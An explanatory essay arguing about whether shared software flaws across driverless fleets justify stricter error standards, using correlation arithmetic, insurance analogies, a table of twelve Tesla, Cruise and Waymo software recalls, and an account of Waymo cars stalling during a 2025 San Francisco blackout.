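# Common-mode failures across automated fleets as a reason for stricter error standards

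## What is the argument, and how does one flaw reach every vehicle?

A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes two or more units fail. It is also a common-mode failure if the units fail in the same way. The distinction comes from fields in which several machines guard against the same danger, especially nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency draws it in its 2022 glossary and lists design deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural phenomena among the possible shared causes. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, reports that in early 1969 the government asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures.

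A company that runs robotaxis (driverless taxis) usually installs the same driving program in all of them, so a mistake in that program exists in every vehicle. A human driver who misjudges a gap in traffic does not pass that mistake on to thousands of other drivers. Some people conclude that machines should have to be safer than the humans they replace by a larger margin than a simple comparison of averages suggests.

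That conclusion concerns the error standard, the highest failure rate at which a company may deploy a system. A simple standard would take the human rate as the limit. Americans drove around 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and 42,795 people died, or about 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, by the figures in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). The safety margin, k, is the human harm rate divided by the machine harm rate on comparable driving. If the national figure were a fair comparison, k = 1 would allow machines 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles and k = 2 would allow about 0.68. (It is not quite fair, since robotaxis mostly drive in cities, at particular speeds and in chosen weather.) The argument from shared flaws is an argument for a higher k, and it has five steps:

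1. Copies of the same software share the same flaws.
2. Shared flaws correlate failures, so that one vehicle's failure makes it more likely that others fail too.
3. Correlated failures produce rare, very large losses.
4. Such losses are worse than the same amount of harm spread over many separate accidents.
5. The error standard for machines should therefore be stricter than a comparison of averages would make it.

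Each step of the argument is open to question. Copies share flaws almost by definition, although a fleet may mix software versions, sensors and vehicle models. Whether shared flaws cause correlated failures depends on what triggers them. Whether correlated failures add up to a very large loss depends on their timing and on what each failure does. Stopping dead in a lane and running a red light are both failures, but their results are very different. The claim that clustered harm is worse is a value judgement, so crash statistics cannot settle it. Someone could also accept every step and still reject stricter error standards, because instead of requiring a lower failure rate, a regulator could limit how many vehicles a single flaw can reach.

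### Independence and correlation in a fleet of 4,000

Two vehicles are independent if a crash by one leaves the other's probability of crashing unchanged. If a crash by one makes a crash by the other more likely, their risks are correlated. The correlation coefficient, r, measures the strength of this relationship. It is 0 for independent vehicles and 1 for vehicles that crash only together.

Take a fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each with a probability of 0.001 of crashing in a given year. The fleet size is realistic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The crash probability is a round number for easy arithmetic. With N vehicles and a crash probability of p, the expected number of crashes is Np, here 4 a year, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures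 how far the yearly count strays from that average, is

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

In the formula, each of the 4,000 vehicles contributes p(1 − p) by itself. Each of the almost 16 million pairings between vehicles (counting each in both directions) contributes r times as much, so a small r can matter a great deal. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial from PlasmoGenEpi, uses it to correct for clustered samples, where people in the same cluster resemble one another.

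The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is a number of crashes:

| Correlation (r) | Average crashes per year | Standard deviation | Years with no crash | Years with 20 or more crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.8% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 4 | 12.8 | about 69% | about 6% |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 99.9% | 0.1% (all 4,000 crash) |

The last two figures in the row for r = 0.01 depend on a further assumption, because the correlation does not determine the whole distribution. They were calculated as if the whole fleet shared one crash probability that varies from year to year, following a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities. Other assumptions with the same standard deviation would give different figures.

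The average is 4 in every row, so the three fleets would look equally safe if compared by average alone, but their records would be very different. With r = 0.01, a fleet would have three clean years in a row about one time in three, and an observer could easily think it much safer than it is. Such a run would be almost impossible with independent vehicles.

The formula also complicates the argument's conclusion, because a stricter error standard lowers p but leaves r unchanged. If r stays at 0.01 and p falls by half, the average falls from 4 crashes to 2, but the standard deviation falls only from 12.8 to about 9. The fleet is safer by ordinary measures, but its bad years are proportionally further from its average than before.

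Insurers have long had to deal with this arithmetic. In *The Unholy Trinity* (2009), a paper on catastrophic risks, Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke imagine a company with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss. Expected claims are $1 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $99,500, and the company needs about $1.26 million to keep its chance of insolvency below half a percent. If every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1, expected claims are still $1 million, but the standard deviation rises to $3.15 million and the company needs about $9.1 million, roughly nine times expected claims. That multiple measures how much money the insurer must have ready for a bad year, so it does not carry over directly to k, which concerns how often people get hurt.

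A correlation can also be too small to notice between individual pairs and still cause most of the variation in the total. When Kousky and Cooke compared flood insurance claims in randomly chosen pairs of US counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and 91 percent of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they compared the total claims of 100 random counties with those of another 100, the average correlation rose to 0.23. With groups of 500, it reached 0.71. Similarly, an analyst who compared robotaxis two at a time might find no correlation, even if the fleet's yearly total varied widely.

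A larger fleet does not solve the problem either. If Waymo's fleet grows to 20,000 vehicles and the invented crash probability stays the same, the average is 20 crashes a year. If vehicles crash independently, the standard deviation falls from half the average to less than a quarter of it, because good and bad luck cancel out across more vehicles. With r = 0.01, it stays above three times the average at both fleet sizes.

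None of this yet proves that losses have a fat tail, meaning that very large losses are far more likely than a bell curve with the same spread would suggest. In Kousky and Cooke's working definition, the probability of a loss greater than x falls only as a power of x once x is large. A portfolio can have correlated losses without a fat tail, or the reverse. A fleet's crash count cannot be fat-tailed in the strict sense, because a fleet of 4,000 can have at most 4,000 vehicles in crashes at once. Below that limit, though, the distribution can closely resemble a fat-tailed one, as the 6 percent of years with 20 or more crashes suggests.

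A yearly variance also doesn't show timing. Forty crashes could all happen in one evening or be spread over the year at three or four a month, and emergency services would find the single evening far harder to handle. A shock is one event that causes failures in many units within a short time. The shock size, S, is the number of harmful outcomes, such as injuries, that it produces.

### Why identical copies do not always fail together

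No real fleet matches the bottom row of the table, in which all 4,000 vehicles crash or none do. Identical software behaves identically only when it receives identical inputs, and two robotaxis on different streets receive different inputs.

Nuclear engineers distinguish a flaw from the event that triggers it. According to the NRC guidance, a design defect can stay hidden through development and testing until some event, outside stress or plant condition triggers it in several redundant parts of a system. The guidance also states that, except for fairly simple designs, nobody can test such digital systems fully or know all the ways they may fail. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), who model software failures in digital control systems, define a common-cause failure as one that needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that makes the components fail concurrently. Identical code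 provides the shared cause, but a common-cause failure also requires a separate coupling mechanism.

In a reactor, redundant channels are often already coupled because they monitor the same plant at the same moment. Cars in a fleet are more dispersed, so a low sun may confuse the cameras of one car heading west while another, a mile away on a shaded street, drives normally. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the same car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

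One crash in Cummings's essay shows how a whole fleet can share a flaw that causes harm in only one place. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a faulty model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded that reading. Any other Cruise car with that model might have made the same error behind a similar bus, but the others were elsewhere that day.

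EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, points out that defensive design can make some classes of defect harmless by preventing the conditions that trigger them. It considers the real aim to be software that is highly unlikely to behave unsafely, rather than software without defects. This weakens the argument that shared flaws lead to correlated failures, at least for triggers that designers can foresee. Public roads produce many triggers that nobody foresaw, such as the articulated bus.

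### Three patterns of shared failure

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* on 20 July 2024, a day after a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. He gives nine examples of shared causes that could affect every car of a given make or fleet. They range from botched updates to wildfires and fall into three patterns according to when the vehicles fail.

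In **scattered triggering**, every copy has the flaw, but local conditions set it off in different vehicles at different times. Koopman's example is a hardware defect that appears only in rare circumstances, such as the Intel FDIV bug, which made 1990s Pentium processors get certain divisions wrong. The Cruise bus crash also fits this pattern. So does a Volvo defect of July 2025 from Koopman's running list of *potentially deadly automotive software*. The brakes did not work after the car had coasted downhill for a while, so owners in flat areas might never have discovered the defect.

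Experts disagree on whether scattered failures count as common-cause failures. The industry standards quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* count only failures that occur "within a relatively short time". The IAEA's definition has no such limit, so it includes scattered failures. Under either definition, the harm from scattered failures is spread out much like the harm from ordinary accidents, and much of it will already be in the average crash rate, provided the fleet has driven enough miles to encounter the trigger. Scattered failures therefore give the weakest support for an extra margin on top of the average.

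**A simultaneous shock** happens when something outside the vehicles, or a service they all depend on, affects many of them at once. One of Koopman's examples is a city-wide power cut that turns off the traffic lights and leaves a whole self-driving fleet unable to handle the intersections. Waymo's cars later stalled across San Francisco during a power outage, as Nakamura (2026) notes in *100 Robotaxis Froze on a Chinese Highway at the Same Time*. In another example, people who have given up their own cars need robotaxis to escape a wildfire, but the robotaxis will not take a road with flames beside it and nobody can override them. The date can also be a trigger, because the week counter in GPS signals periodically returns to zero and old software that does not expect this can go wrong everywhere at the same instant.

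Shared services produce the same pattern without any unusual event on the road. Koopman asks what would happen if cars could not start because a cloud service that screens for impaired drivers had failed. Something close to this happened less than two years later, in March 2026, when a cyberattack struck a US company that provides ignition interlocks, devices that keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The attackers did not hack any vehicles. Even so, Risk & Insurance's *Cyberattacks On Outside Suppliers Threaten Automakers With Millions In Liability* (2026) cites an estimate by the insurer Munich Re and the testing company TÜV SÜD that the attack directly affected 15,000 to 30,000 vehicles among roughly 150,000 users, or 10 to 20 percent. The failures were strongly but far from perfectly correlated, and the estimated losses were financial, at $500 to $2,000 per vehicle.

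In a smaller case involving self-driving cars, Cummings describes a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre. In most of these examples, vehicles stopped or would not start. Large-scale crashes have so far appeared more in warnings than in actual incidents. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, argued in *Kill Switch* (2019) that where millions of connected cars run the same software, a single exploit could affect them simultaneously and potentially cause thousands of deaths. This is a scenario, and the figure does not estimate its likelihood.

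An operator can update the software of an entire fleet overnight, and a mistake in the update then reaches every vehicle. Koopman writes that the defect can be in the carmaker's own update or in a component from another company, as with CrowdStrike. A corrupted update to a shared map database would work in a similar way. In October 2025, a software update disabled some Jeep 4xe hybrids over a weekend, according to the list of *potentially deadly automotive software*.

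A bad update still needs a trigger to cause failures. If the trigger is rare, failures will occur at scattered times, much as they would with an old flaw. If it is as common as rain or starting the engine, most of the fleet may fail within a day. Unlike the other patterns, a bad update also makes the evidence outdated, because a comparison of averages relies on miles driven with the previous version. A fleet with an excellent record can become worse overnight while its published crash rate stays the same, so a bad update challenges the comparison of averages more directly than scattered triggering does.

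### The cyber-hurricane

Koopman calls a large common-cause loss in software a "cyber-hurricane". Hurricanes are rare in any given town, but when one hits, it tends to destroy the whole town or a group of towns. The same wind reaches every house, so the houses do not fail independently. A hurricane can bankrupt an insurer that has sold too many policies in one place, so insurers buy reinsurance, which spreads the loss among many companies. They may also require precautions before selling a policy, or lower their rates for customers who take them.

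Koopman suggests that reinsurance might similarly protect motor insurers in a cyber-hurricane. The carmaker would be in a worse position, because its own name would be in the news and it could not pass the damage to its reputation on to anyone else. Koopman's example is Hyundai and Kia, whose cars became targets for thieves after videos of an easy way to steal them spread on TikTok. One could add that reinsurance does not reduce the number of people injured, so even a perfectly insured fleet would still cause the harm that worries supporters of a stricter standard.

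Unlike hurricanes, which better houses can't make less frequent, cyber-hurricanes can be made less frequent by the software company that causes them, through testing, design and more careful updates. In that respect, the case for stricter requirements is stronger for software than for storms. A storm also damages only the places along its path, while a bad update can reach vehicles anywhere unless the company limits its spread.

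Koopman recommends defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that a failure in one does not lead straight to disaster. For a town, this includes insurance and building codes that require stronger roofs. Koopman advises carmakers to work out what a cyber-hurricane would look like for their own systems and what could prevent it. The essay supports the first three steps of the argument fairly directly, but it does not propose a lower permitted crash rate, and a building code is more like a design requirement than an error standard.

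### Coding errors in place of driving errors

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings disputes the claim that removing human drivers would remove most crashes. Advocates of automation often infer this from the US road-safety regulator's figure that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings objects that the regulator itself described the driver's error as the last event in a chain of causes, and warned against reading it as the cause of the crash. Poor lighting or bad road design may also have contributed, and an automated vehicle would face the same conditions.

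Cummings's second objection, which is more important here, is that automation moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, where people write the code. Such errors are latent, meaning they exist in the system before anything goes wrong, and Cummings considers them far harder to mitigate for that reason. Matthew Wansley, a law professor whom Brookings quotes, adds that autonomous vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make", so human crash records will be no guide to some of the new errors.

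If this is right, the number of human errors behind crashes could fall while each error affected more people. A tired programmer may endanger people near every car that receives the code, for as long as it is in use, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people near one car during one trip. The essay does not state this consequence for fleets explicitly, but it follows from the point about latent errors when thousands of cars run the same code.

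The crashes that Cummings lists are evidence that coding errors cause harm, but much weaker evidence that they cause it on a fleet-wide scale. A Pony.ai car hit a sign in October 2021, a TuSimple lorry hit a concrete barrier in April 2022, and Cruise cars crashed in June 2022 and March 2023. Each crash involved a single vehicle on a single day, which is the pattern scattered triggering would produce. Cummings opposes a ban or even a pause on automated driving, and asks regulators to define reasonable operating boundaries and issue permits accordingly, but does not ask for a particular value of k.

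## What do fleet-wide software recalls show?

Software recalls are better evidence of how many cars had the same flaw and how often it caused trouble, neither of which Cummings's list of crashes shows. In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect in its software, which it can often fix with a remote update. Twelve recalls are especially relevant. Tesla filed three for driver-assistance features, which steer and control speed but require a human to supervise. Cruise filed one, and Waymo has filed eight since its first in February 2024.

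### How a recall works

A US recall starts when a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, sometimes after long discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The manufacturer then sends NHTSA a Part 573 report, which covers the number of vehicles, the defect, the danger it creates, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy.

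A company can recall a fleet without knowing of any crash or agreeing with the regulator's analysis. Tesla knew of no crashes when it recalled 53,822 cars for rolling through stop signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Tesla also filed two recalls in 2023 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", a phrase that appears in both NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023).

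Manufacturers must write to the owners of recalled vehicles. In its letter about rolling stops, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told owners it had decided that their cars had a safety defect. Manufacturers also report each quarter how many vehicles they have fixed. By the end of 2025, Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Robotaxi companies can skip the letters because they own all the cars in their fleets.

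Nobody has to bring a car to a garage for a software recall, and the company may file the recall long after the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo finished on 26 December 2024 installing software to stop its cars from hitting gates and chains, but filed the recall on 12 May 2025. Companies file other recalls before a full remedy exists, and NHTSA then requires an amended report.

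### Why the number of vehicles is not a number of failures

A software defect is present in every car running the affected version, whereas a bad batch of bolts may affect only some of the recalled cars. In all ten recalls filed up to June 2026, the company reported that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The number of vehicles recalled therefore depends on how many run the software, and it grows with the fleet even if the flaws become no more serious. Waymo's first recall covered 444 vehicles, and its latest two covered 4,488 each.

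Adding up the recall totals is even more misleading, because the same cars appear in several recalls. Waymo's eight recalls total 22,033 vehicles, about five times its fleet. They involved at least 57 known incidents, including 20 collisions.

The recalls are also easy to miscount, because Waymo filed two on the same day in November 2026 and filed the June 2026 recall in two versions, the second in July, after it had installed the remedy. Counting each recall number once gives eight.

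The table covers all twelve recalls. Its figures come from the companies' filings, with two exceptions. The Autopilot crash data come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the regulator's summary of its investigation. The November 2026 rows rely on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). FSD Beta is the test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which was a driver-assistance feature despite its name.

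| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Defect | Known incidents | Injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022 | Tesla | 53,822 | FSD Beta could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph | None | None known | Remote update to disable the feature |
| Feb 2023 | Tesla | 362,758 | FSD Beta could break traffic rules in four situations | 18 warranty claims, possibly related | None known | Remote update |
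| Nov 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Car could pull over, instead of staying still, after hitting a person on the ground | 1 collision | 1 pedestrian, hit first by a human driver | Software update before driverless service could resume |
| Dec 2023 | Tesla | 2,031,220 | Autopilot's controls could be too weak to prevent driver misuse | 9 warranty claims in the filing; 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's analysis | 14 deaths, at least 49 injuries | Remote update with more alerts and checks |
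| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a vehicle towed at an angle would move | 2 collisions | None | Software update |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Car could hit a pole standing within the road's boundaries | 1 collision | None | Software and map updates |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions | None | Software update |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Car could drive on past a school bus that was still showing its stop signals | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | None | Software update |
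| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Car could slow down, but not stop, for a flooded lane on a faster road | 1 car, unoccupied | None reported | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending at filing |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Car could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through at speed | At least 13 entries | None reported | Software update and operational changes |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Car could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | 11 incidents, no collisions | None | Freeway driving halted; final remedy pending |
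| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Car could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | 1 collision | None reported | Software update |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. That was the number recalled in June, when Waymo recalled only freeway-capable cars with its fifth-generation system. The November recalls also included the sixth generation, so 4,488 vehicles is a more plausible total.

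### Shared flaws with rare triggers

Waymo's utility-pole recall shows that a shared flaw may cause a crash only when several conditions coincide. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulled over at low speed in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explained that four conditions had to be true at once. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The perception system had to give it a low "damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there could be nothing else nearby that the car would steer around. All 672 cars had the flaw, but Waymo reported only one collision.

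The gates and chains were a more common trigger, with 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, or one every six or seven weeks.

Cruise's recall is the only one of the twelve with a published estimate of how often the failure would recur. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

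That is 1 to 10 such collisions per 100 million miles. The national rate of 1.35 deaths over the same distance is not directly comparable, because death is a worse outcome, but one flaw in one subsystem was clearly enough to matter to a fleet's average. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year, Cruise's 950 cars would have had between one such collision every two years and about five a year. A fleet of 20,000 would have 10 to 100 a year, spread over many streets and months.

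Some shared defects are deliberate. Tesla designed its cars to roll through stop signs if the driver had turned the function on, the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph, no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists were in sight, visibility was good, and no road entering the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and told NHTSA 15 months later that it knew of no related crashes. Thousands of cars could behave in the same unlawful way without a known injury. The FSD Beta recall of February 2023 covered similar behaviour, such as driving through lights that had been yellow for some time and going straight on from turn-only lanes.

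A recall covers a particular defect, so its incident count can be much smaller than the number of crashes involving the product. Tesla reported no injuries from the four situations in the FSD Beta recall, but NHTSA later attributed 15 crashes and two injuries to FSD Beta up to August 2022. Both statements can be true, because the crashes may have had causes other than those four situations.

### Autopilot, the deadly exception

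Tesla's recall of December 2023 concerned Autopilot's weak safeguards against inattentive drivers. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. If a driver stopped watching the road and Autopilot then encountered something it could not handle, both might fail to react in time.

In its filing, Tesla listed nine warranty claims that might be related. NHTSA had by then reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It excluded many, for instance because another driver was at fault or Autopilot had not been fully engaged. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA also counted 49 injuries, but the true number is probably higher because its breakdown gives injuries only for the 143 crashes up to August 2022.

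The investigators repeatedly found the same kind of failure. In 59 of the 109 crashes where they could measure how long the hazard had been visible, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with suitable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Crashes with late or no evasive action occurred on every version of Tesla's hardware. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, which suggests that the weakness was in the design rather than in one faulty batch of cars.

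This is strong evidence that a shared flaw can kill people, but the 211 crashes were spread over more than five and a half years, at about three a month. The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people, and none killed more than two. The human supervisor also complicates the comparison with robotaxis, since each of these failures required an inattentive driver as well as a weak safeguard. Drivers look away at different times, which helps explain why the crashes did not coincide.

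The true crash rate is unknown. Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes that police record. Robotaxi companies own and monitor their cars, so their counts should be more complete. (In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's remedy was adequate, under the title *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), an NHTSA document.)

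### A flaw that arrived in an update

Of the twelve recalls, the school-bus recall is the clearest example of an update making a fleet worse. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

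Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first known violation followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. The company later linked 12 traffic citations to the flaw, all between 25 September and 14 November. No collision occurred. Engineers traced the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, but violations continued.

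A bad update reached the whole fleet within weeks, but the failures still happened one at a time. School buses are common, but a car had to meet one in the right position and then misjudge whether it was blocking the way. Twelve citations in seven weeks may be a considerable undercount, since most violations happen without a police officer or camera nearby. Even if there were more violations, they would still be scattered across different streets.

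As with any bad update, Waymo's past crash record could not have revealed the flaw. Even a crash rate calculated during those weeks would not have shown it, because passing a school bus causes a crash only if a child or another vehicle is in the way.

### Several cars, one place

Some of the failures clustered. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

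Two human drivers could also hit the same badly towed pickup, but that would be quite a coincidence. It was much less surprising for these two cars, because they ran identical software and met almost the same scene. This is a common-mode failure even under the narrower industry definition, which requires the failures to happen close together in time. The shock size S was 2 if we count collisions as the harmful outcomes, or zero if we count only injuries.

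Larger clusters followed when Waymo's cars began to encounter freeway construction. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

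Chance is a poor explanation for seven entries in one day. Even if the fleet averaged one such entry a day, far more than the known incidents suggest, seven or more independent entries would occur on the same day only about once in 12,000 days. Confusing cones can mislead human drivers too, so the site may have caused part of the clustering. But the cars shared software, which made each of them likely to misread the same cones in the same way.

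### The Highway 101 incidents

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These entries would be another small cluster if they happened in quick succession, but would look like scattered failures if they happened on different days.

Published accounts conflict on whether the three entries were one incident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described them as a single incident, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The Machine Record, which summarises other news reports, places them "on separate occasions". A Waymo spokesperson referred to incidents in the plural and said they had involved no injuries or collisions.

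The dates favour the DMV's version. Rivers, who cites the recall documents, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Rivers also places the three construction-zone entries one day before another Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. If the three entries were on 9 November, the police incident was on 10 November, the day before the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November.

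The reports therefore most likely describe three cars at the same closure on the same day. They do not establish whether the cars arrived minutes or hours apart. "One occasion" fairly describes the day and place, but the reports do not support saying that the cars failed simultaneously.

The shared date is only modest evidence that the failures were correlated. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, there would be about a 6 percent chance of at least one day with three or more in the 40 days to 9 November. The shared location makes coincidence much less likely. Any Waymo car passing that closure would have encountered much the same cones and signs, and all of them ran software prone to the same mistake.

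Three cars at speed in a work zone could each have hit a group of workers, or one could have hit several people. They hit nobody, so the shock size, measured in injuries, was zero, although this may have been partly luck.

### Which pattern the recalls fit

Nine of the twelve recalls fit scattered triggering, including the school-bus recall, in which an update introduced the flaw but the cars failed separately. The other three, over the towed pickup, the construction zones and the closed freeway lanes, include local clusters of failures. None of the twelve involved a large part of a fleet failing at once. The largest known cluster, on 18 May 2026, involved seven of the 3,871 cars that then had the flaw, or fewer than one in 500.

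The recalls are direct evidence that copies of software share flaws, which is the first step of the argument. The clusters also support the second step on a small scale, since a failure by one car at a construction site made a failure by the next car there more likely. The recalls provide no example of the third step, a rare and very large loss. Apart from Autopilot, the incidents behind these recalls are known to have hurt only one person, the pedestrian in the Cruise case.

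A fleet can also have scattered flaws and still have a good average safety record. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that comparison is fair, k is 20 for serious crashes. That figure already includes any serious crashes that led to the recalls, so adding a further margin for them would count them twice.

But recalls are poor evidence about the largest losses. They record defects that a company or regulator has found in a product, and none of Waymo's eight recalls covers the cars that stalled across San Francisco during a power outage. The period is also short, with less than three years between Waymo's first recall and the latest two. Three years without a mass-casualty event would rule out only a rate above about one a year, at 95 percent confidence. Supporters of a stricter standard worry about events much rarer than that.

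The number of incidents behind a recall can also be a poor guide to how many cars the next trigger might reach. Waymo's flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on the same day it restricted driving where flooding was likely. A utility pole in an alley endangers one car at a time, but a heavy storm can flood many roads in a city within an hour. All 3,791 cars had the flaw, so the number that drove into the water would have depended on how many were on those roads.

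## When has one cause struck many vehicles or aircraft?

The largest cluster in the recall filings involved seven cars. Robotaxis have twice stopped in much larger numbers. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made more than 1,500 stops of at least two minutes during a blackout, and in Wuhan in March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in traffic on a single evening. Police in Wuhan found no injuries, and San Francisco's agencies have not attributed any to the stalled cars. In the deadliest example, a design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

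### San Francisco: too few people to ask

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

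The timeline below combines two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Waymo submitted one (Waymo, 2026). San Francisco's transport agency submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
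| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car stops on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
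| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

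Most of the cars could handle a dark traffic signal. Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars whose requests were at the back of the queue stayed where they were.

Cars that are miles apart can delay one another if they share a queue for remote help. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute (an invented figure, like the others here). At 15 requests a minute, a car gets its answer almost immediately. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Requests have risen by only two thirds, but waits have gone from seconds to minutes, and they will keep growing until demand falls or more workers log on. This is a common-cause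 failure even though no car has broken down, because the queue is a coupling mechanism through which the cars hold each other up.

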